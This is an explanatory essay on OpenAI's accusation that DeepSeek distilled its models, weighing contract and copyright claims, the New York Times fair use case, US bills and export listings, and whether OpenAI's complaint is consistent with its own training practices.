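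No court could undo the release of R1. DeepSeek published the weights under a licence that lets anyone copy, change and sell the model, and people around the world downloaded them. Within days Microsoft was offering R1 on its cloud service. An injunction might make DeepSeek remove its official copy, but the people who had downloaded R1 never promised OpenAI anything. OpenAI also has no apparent copyright in R1 that would let it demand that websites take the model down.

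A company is more likely to sue when it has a signed contract with a partner that the courts can reach. For example, the legal database company Fastcase is suing Alexi, which had licensed its data (Proskauer, 2025). Fastcase alleges that Alexi used the data to train a competing research product, and Alexi denies any breach. Henderson and Lemley suggest that OpenAI also has a reason to avoid a test case. AI companies that scrape the web benefit if courts refuse to enforce other websites' terms, so a victory over DeepSeek could help those websites enforce their terms against OpenAI.

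### What the companies and Washington have done instead

AI companies have mostly closed accounts and made public accusations. Anthropic said in February 2026 that the Chinese companies had violated its "terms of service and regional access restrictions", Fortune (2026) reported. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Says DeepSeek, MiniMax Distilled AI Models for Gains* (2026) also described the charge as a breach of the terms. Gizmodo pointed out that Anthropic did not accuse the companies of anything definitively illegal.

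Anthropic attributed about 150,000 of the 16 million exchanges to DeepSeek, under 1% of the total, and 3.4 million to Moonshot. Sokhansanj thinks DeepSeek's share may be closer to ordinary industry practice. He quotes Elon Musk, who testified in his suit against OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that "generally AI companies distill other AI companies". But Anthropic counted only exchanges with Claude, so its figures don't show how much DeepSeek took from ChatGPT.

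Sharing information would help the companies recognise a customer whom a rival had already banned, but competitors who agree on whom to exclude risk breaking antitrust law. Sokhansanj and the White House both favour making this sharing easier, and Sokhansanj proposes a specific antitrust exemption. In an April 2026 memo to federal agencies, the White House treated foreign distillation as a national security threat but called legitimate distillation a "vital part" of making open models. The memo does not give OpenAI a new right to sue.

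A bill in Congress would go further. The Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, which the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved without opposition in April 2026, provides for a public list of offenders and for sanctions against them. 何 (2026) reports in *美國防堵AI模型竊取法案引疑慮 恐阻礙創新* that critics think the bill relies too heavily on breaches of terms of service. Private companies write those terms and can change them at any time, so a company could in effect decide what conduct led to federal sanctions. The critics would require both deliberate account fraud and systematic extraction, along with a public summary of the evidence for each accusation. In mid-November Hansen (2026), in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*, was still urging the government to pass the bill.

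A milder bipartisan bill, the AI Cyber Defense Act, appeared in October 2026. It would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology write voluntary standards for preventing distillation by entities from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. Johnson notes that the institute would first have to define a distillation attack and distinguish it from ordinary sharing among developers.

The administration could act without Congress by putting DeepSeek on the Entity List, which restricts US exports to the organisations named on it. *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) reported in June that an interagency panel had approved the listing, but the administration had held off to avoid friction with Beijing. By mid-October, the administration had still listed no Chinese company over distillation, according to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight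 Models* (Zhou, 2026). A listing would make it harder for DeepSeek to buy US technology but would not compensate OpenAI.

Technical defences may be having more effect than the contracts. Zhou writes that in October Anthropic stopped users from editing earlier parts of a conversation in ways that helped them extract Claude's reasoning. The Chinese company Z.AI then missed its November target for releasing GLM-5.5, partly because of better safeguards against distillation, according to a person familiar with the matter cited in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). This is one anonymous account of one company's delay, and new US limits on Chinese companies' use of overseas data centres could delay the model further.

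## Is OpenAI's complaint consistent with how it trained its own models?

OpenAI's complaint is consistent with how it trained its own models if it is claiming only that DeepSeek's employees lied to open accounts and broke an agreement, although publishers and authors accuse OpenAI of comparable conduct. The complaint is much less consistent if OpenAI is claiming that nobody should learn from another company's work in order to compete with it, because OpenAI is in federal court in New York defending its own right to do roughly that.

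### The charge

In January 2025 the technology site 404 Media, in *OpenAI Furious DeepSeek Might Have Stolen All the Data*, responded to OpenAI's accusation with typed laughter. It called it "incredibly ironic" that OpenAI was complaining of a practice it had used itself, having gathered data from all of humankind without authorisation and sometimes in breach of other sites' terms. Engadget, in *OpenAI suddenly thinks intellectual property theft is not cool, actually*, recalled OpenAI's statement to a House of Lords committee that training today's leading models without copyrighted materials would be "impossible". PC Gamer's *The brass balls on these guys* quoted the critic Ed Zitron, who called OpenAI "the company built on stealing literally the entire internet".

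By 2026, critics were also accusing the US government of hypocrisy. Klaassen (2026) argues in *The AI Model Distillation Paradox* that Washington cannot call it fair use when American companies train on the world's writing but a malicious attack when Chinese companies train on American models' answers.

These critics treat three separate accusations as one: that OpenAI copied protected works without permission, that it ignored other sites' terms while insisting on its own, and that it wants protection for ChatGPT's answers that it denies to the people whose writing it used. Each needs its own answer. Nobody disputes that OpenAI trained on copyrighted text without asking every owner. The main issue in *New York Times v. OpenAI* is whether that was unlawful.

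### The New York Times case

The Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023. It said they had copied millions of its articles to build products that compete with it, and that ChatGPT could repeat some articles nearly word for word. According to Loeb & Loeb's *New York Times v. Microsoft Corp* (2025), this case and similar suits by other news organisations included claims of copyright infringement, contributing to infringement by others, removing copyright notices, unfair competition and trademark dilution. The Times did not sue for breach of its terms of service.

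OpenAI's main defence is fair use. A court weighs four factors: the purpose of the copying, the nature of the original, the amount copied and the effect on the original's market. OpenAI's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), filed on 4 September, addresses all four. OpenAI says it copied news articles "to distill broad patterns of human language and facts about the world", a different purpose from informing readers. It says the articles are largely factual, and that it needed whole articles for training but designed its models not to display them. Its expert found 24 word-for-word repetitions in a sample of 20 million ChatGPT conversations, or about one in 830,000. OpenAI adds that the Times has more subscribers than ever, and that more than 95% of the Times works at issue predate OpenAI's founding in 2015.

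The publishers filed their own motion the same day. According to PPC Land's *OpenAI and Microsoft ask judge to end 10.8 million article copyright case*, they list 10.8 million works and say that OpenAI and Microsoft copied entire archives to build products that answer the questions readers used to bring to news sites. The low rate of repetition helps OpenAI on market harm, but it does not resolve the objection to copying the articles in the first place. The public cannot yet judge the publishers' evidence of lost traffic because most of it is redacted.

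Judge Sidney Stein has narrowed the case without deciding its central question. In April 2025 he dismissed the unfair competition claims and several claims about copyright notices, but let the main infringement claims proceed. In August 2026 he dismissed the Times's trademark dilution claim and its claim that OpenAI had materially contributed to infringement by ChatGPT's users. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Judge Stein denies News Plaintiffs leave to add new contributory infringement claim* (2026) explains that the publishers had already agreed to drop these claims, after a Supreme Court ruling in another case undercut the contribution theory. OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit* presents the dismissals as proof that the claims could not survive scrutiny.

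The publishers opposed OpenAI's motion on 23 October, and Stein had still not ruled when *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026) reviewed the case on 2 November. The Wikimedia Foundation, which supported neither side, told Stein that training the models was likely fair use, but that fetching web pages and reproducing them in ChatGPT's answers likely was not. Axios' *Historic NYT v. OpenAI copyright battle heats up* put any trial in 2027. Critics who call OpenAI's training theft are therefore stating a legal conclusion that neither Stein nor a higher court has yet reached.

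### The government's two positions

OpenAI's most powerful supporter is the federal government. The U.S. Department of Justice argues in its *Statement of Interest of the United States* (1 September 2026) that training on written works is "exceedingly transformative", because the model learns patterns of "vocabulary, syntax, and knowledge" and does not reproduce the author's expression. The department wants the court to judge copying for training separately from anything the model later writes. It also argues that competition counts as market harm only when it comes from a substitute for the author's protected expression.

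Their example is the writer Joan Didion, who as a teenager typed out Hemingway's stories to learn how the sentences worked. She later competed with him for readers, and nobody thinks she owed him money for learning from his work. The department also warned that licensing fees would handicap American companies against rivals in countries that do not consistently respect US intellectual property.

The law professor Matthew Sag agrees with most of this but finds the separation between training and answers too rigid. He imagines a model trained only on the Harry Potter novels that reliably produces close imitations of them. Its answers would clearly be evidence of the purpose of the training. He also notes that Stein is free to ignore the filing.

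The NSA, CISA and FBI published their advisory on DeepSeek a week later. They call distillation "legitimate and useful" in general but object to the use of proxies and shared accounts to get around restrictions. The two documents do not flatly contradict each other, because a government can believe both that training is lawful and that deceiving a supplier is wrong.

But the agencies also complain that the Chinese companies extracted "proprietary functionalities and capabilities", which is an objection to what the models learned. Klaassen's criticism is fair on this point, because the objection is difficult to reconcile with the Justice Department's filing. If Didion could copy out Hemingway to learn how his sentences worked, it is hard to see why a model should not be allowed to study ChatGPT's solutions to learn how they work.

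### Would OpenAI's defence also protect DeepSeek?

ChatGPT's answers probably aren't protected by copyright, so DeepSeek may not need a fair use defence. Treating the answers as if they were protected like newspaper articles is still a good way to test OpenAI's consistency.

OpenAI would have a better fair use argument than DeepSeek about the purpose of its copying, because it used news articles to build a system that also translates, writes code and drafts letters, whereas DeepSeek, if the accusation is true, used a chatbot's answers to build another chatbot. Two California judges ruled for AI companies in June 2025 in cases closer to OpenAI's conduct. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, Judge William Alsup held that training Claude on lawfully bought books was fair use, and in *Kadrey v. Meta*, Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta over its training on authors' books. Both judges called the training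 highly transformative, and neither company had used the books simply to make more books.

The closest precedent to what DeepSeek allegedly did is *Thomson Reuters v. Ross*. Thomson Reuters owns the legal database Westlaw, whose editors write short summaries of points of law. The company refused to license Westlaw material to Ross Intelligence, a start-up building a rival legal search tool, and Ross obtained material based on the summaries through a contractor. On 29 September 2026 the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court in Philadelphia, held that training the tool on that material was not fair use.

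If ChatGPT's answers were protected by copyright, OpenAI would surely cite *Ross* against DeepSeek, which, like Ross, built a direct rival from material its owner would not have licensed for that purpose. DeepSeek could reply that the judges distinguished Ross's search tool from generative AI, which writes new text. The Times can also cite the ruling against OpenAI, to the extent that ChatGPT competes with newspapers, and OpenAI would make the same reply. The decision does not bind Stein, who sits in a different circuit.

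OpenAI's complaint is harder to reconcile with its own argument about market harm. The company argues that a publisher cannot complain of losing readers who wanted only facts, because copyright does not protect facts. If a customer leaves ChatGPT for R1, which explains in its own words that speed is distance divided by time, OpenAI loses a sale but, by its own reasoning, suffers no harm that copyright recognises.

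OpenAI could object to that loss only under a broader theory, such as the one Chhabria suggested in *Kadrey*. He thought a model might harm authors by flooding the market with competing works, even if none of them copied the originals. He ruled for Meta because the authors had presented no meaningful evidence of this harm, so his suggestion is not binding even in his own court. The Times and the other publishers now rely on his theory. According to PPC Land, they calculate that OpenAI's technology can generate a million 500-word news-style articles for about $6,800. The Justice Department rejects the theory, and accepting it would endanger OpenAI's own defence.

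One could still argue that DeepSeek's competition harms OpenAI more than OpenAI's harms the Times, because R1 can replace ChatGPT for most uses, while ChatGPT cannot gather news firsthand. But the difference is one of degree, and the Times would answer that it still has to pay for the reporting.

OpenAI made the tension worse by telling Congress that DeepSeek was trying to "free-ride" on American laboratories. In its court brief, OpenAI says that those who spend "sweat or shoe-leather" on reporting facts gain no monopoly over them, and that nobody owns language, grammar or style. It is right about the law, but the same principle leaves others free to learn from ChatGPT's methods and style, however much OpenAI spent on developing them. So when OpenAI complains of free-riding, the most persuasive of the three accusations is that it wants a protection it denies to others.

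### Access and promises

OpenAI's best reply is that its complaint against DeepSeek rests on contract, not copyright. Someone who thinks the public should be free to read and learn from newspapers can still object when a customer accepts a condition and secretly breaks it. OpenAI's crawlers mostly collected pages that anyone could open, whereas DeepSeek's employees allegedly hid their identities to get answers that OpenAI had refused to sell them. If DeepSeek did what OpenAI says, this reply answers much of the hypocrisy charge, but it also raises the question of how well OpenAI has kept to other companies' terms.

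In the best-known example, the Times reported in April 2024 that OpenAI had transcribed more than a million hours of YouTube videos and used the text to train GPT-4. YouTube's terms restrict automated access and bar people from using its videos outside the service. YouTube's chief executive, Neal Mohan, said that training on the videos would clearly violate the terms, though he did not know whether OpenAI had done so. The Times was already suing OpenAI when it published the report, and no court has tested the claim.

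The Times's terms allow only personal, non-commercial use of its journalism, and in August 2023 it added an explicit ban on using that journalism to train AI. OpenAI had collected much of its data before then. Its crawlers also collected pages without clicking to accept any terms, and US courts are less willing to enforce terms that a site merely posts than terms that a customer accepts when opening an account. OpenAI may therefore have disregarded the Times's wishes without breaking a contract.

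Ziff Davis, the publisher of CNET and PCMag, accused OpenAI of ignoring robots.txt, a text file that tells crawlers which pages of a website to leave alone. In December 2025 Stein held that such a file does not control access in the sense required by the DMCA. *Ziff Davis v OpenAI key copyright litigation ruling* (Sookman, 2025) describes this as the first ruling of its kind in AI litigation. Ignoring a notice of this sort is different from evading working restrictions, which is what OpenAI says DeepSeek did. But OpenAI now asks the court to give robots.txt a good deal of weight, arguing that publishers who knew of ChatGPT's browsing feature and did not block it had consented to its copying their pages. OpenAI makes this argument only about browsing, not training. Even so, it treats a website's failure to opt out as permission, while expecting a sentence in its own terms to bind everyone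 who opens an account.

Two other allegations come closer to what OpenAI says DeepSeek did. The publishers say that OpenAI obtained the New York Times Annotated Corpus, which contains more than 1.8 million articles, under a licence that restricted it to non-commercial education, research and technology development. They also point out that Common Crawl, the web archive OpenAI used for training, requires its users to respect the terms of the sites it copied. If OpenAI accepted these conditions and then used the material in commercial models, it too broke a promise in order to train its models. Whether it broke the corpus licence depends partly on when it obtained the corpus and which models it trained on it, because OpenAI began as a nonprofit research laboratory.

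OpenAI also faces claims that it downloaded books from pirate libraries. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Can't Shake Download Claims in Books Copyright Suit* (2025) reported that Stein refused to strike those claims in October 2025. In September 2026, the Authors Guild and its co-plaintiffs asked him to hold OpenAI liable for pirating their works. *Bartz* offers a principled approach to such cases, under which a lawful use does not excuse obtaining the material unlawfully. Alsup approved of training on purchased books but held that Anthropic had no right to build a permanent library of pirated ones, and Anthropic later settled with the authors for $1.5 billion. The same approach counts against DeepSeek if it used false accounts and against OpenAI if it used pirate libraries.

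If OpenAI relies on contract, DeepSeek would also argue that federal copyright law preempts the competing-models clause. OpenAI successfully made the same argument when the Times sued it for unfair competition. OpenAI can answer that a promise differs from a general duty to compete fairly, and some courts would agree, but it would be asking a court to read narrowly a doctrine it has already benefited from.

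### The security argument

American AI companies also say that distillation spreads dangerous abilities. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) warns that a distilled model is unlikely to keep the original's safeguards against helping with bioweapons or cyberattacks. The Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation*, a brief from an industry body that includes OpenAI, makes the same point. If the danger is real, OpenAI's copying of newspapers does not reduce it, so the hypocrisy charge does not rebut this argument.

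The security argument supports rules about dangerous models better than it supports OpenAI's competing-models clause. Sokhansanj urges policymakers to ask how much distillation contributes to the threat before they restrict it. A company can also release a dangerous model that it trained entirely on web pages, and a distiller can add its own safeguards. OpenAI's clause bans a rival model even if it has excellent safeguards, but permits a reckless model that does not compete.

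### Common practice and DeepSeek's own licences

Distillation is routine. Lee (2026), in *The Law of Knowledge Distillation*, calls it a staple, and Anthropic describes it as "widely used and legitimate" in the same post that accuses DeepSeek. But companies mostly distill their own models or those they have permission to use, so the fact that distillation is common does not excuse breaking a rival's terms.

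Elon Musk was asked in 2026, while testifying in his suit against OpenAI, whether his company xAI had distilled OpenAI's models to train its chatbot, Grok. He acknowledged that it partly had. The intelligence agencies name Grok among the models that the six Chinese companies distilled between them, so xAI is both an alleged victim and, by its owner's account, a distiller. OpenAI has apparently not sued xAI over it. The testimony makes training on a competitor's answers look less exceptional, but it does not show that American companies use thousands of false accounts to do it. The researcher Nathan Lambert makes this distinction in Interconnects' *The distillation panic*. He wants to stop Chinese laboratories from hacking or jailbreaking to get more data, but fears that the phrase "distillation attack" will discredit a technique that academics and businesses need.

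DeepSeek lets others do what OpenAI accuses it of doing. It released R1 under the permissive MIT licence and said explicitly that people could use the model to train other models. At the same time, it changed the user agreement for its online services to allow distillation from their answers. DeepSeek itself used R1's answers to train six smaller models, built on open models from Alibaba and Meta. So DeepSeek does not demand a protection that it denies to OpenAI, but allowing distillation of its own model gives it no right to break an agreement about someone else's.

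### Does hypocrisy matter in court?

DeepSeek could try to use the charge of hypocrisy as a legal defence called unclean hands, which stops a party from winning a claim if it has behaved badly in the same matter. Courts developed the defence for requests for remedies such as injunctions, but in California, whose law governs most of OpenAI's contracts, it can also defeat a claim for damages. The misconduct must relate directly to the dealings in dispute.

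The defence would probably fail. If OpenAI wronged the Times, it did so years earlier in a separate matter, and that wrong did not deceive DeepSeek or cause anyone to open a false account. DeepSeek could argue that OpenAI used unlawfully copied text to build the service it is trying to protect, but it would first have to show that the copying was unlawful, and even then the injured parties would be the publishers. The defence would be stronger if, for instance, OpenAI had used deception to extract answers from DeepSeek's models during the same dispute, but nobody has produced evidence of that.

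OpenAI has itself struggled to use a charge of inconsistency against an opponent. It says the New York Times's use of AI is inconsistent with the newspaper's lawsuit, and it and Microsoft asked for records of that use. SDNY Blog's *New York Times AI Use Not Relevant to Microsoft's Fair Use Defense* reports that Magistrate Judge Ona Wang refused the request because fair use depends on what the defendant did with the copyrighted works. OpenAI still devoted part of its September 2026 brief to how Times staff use its models.
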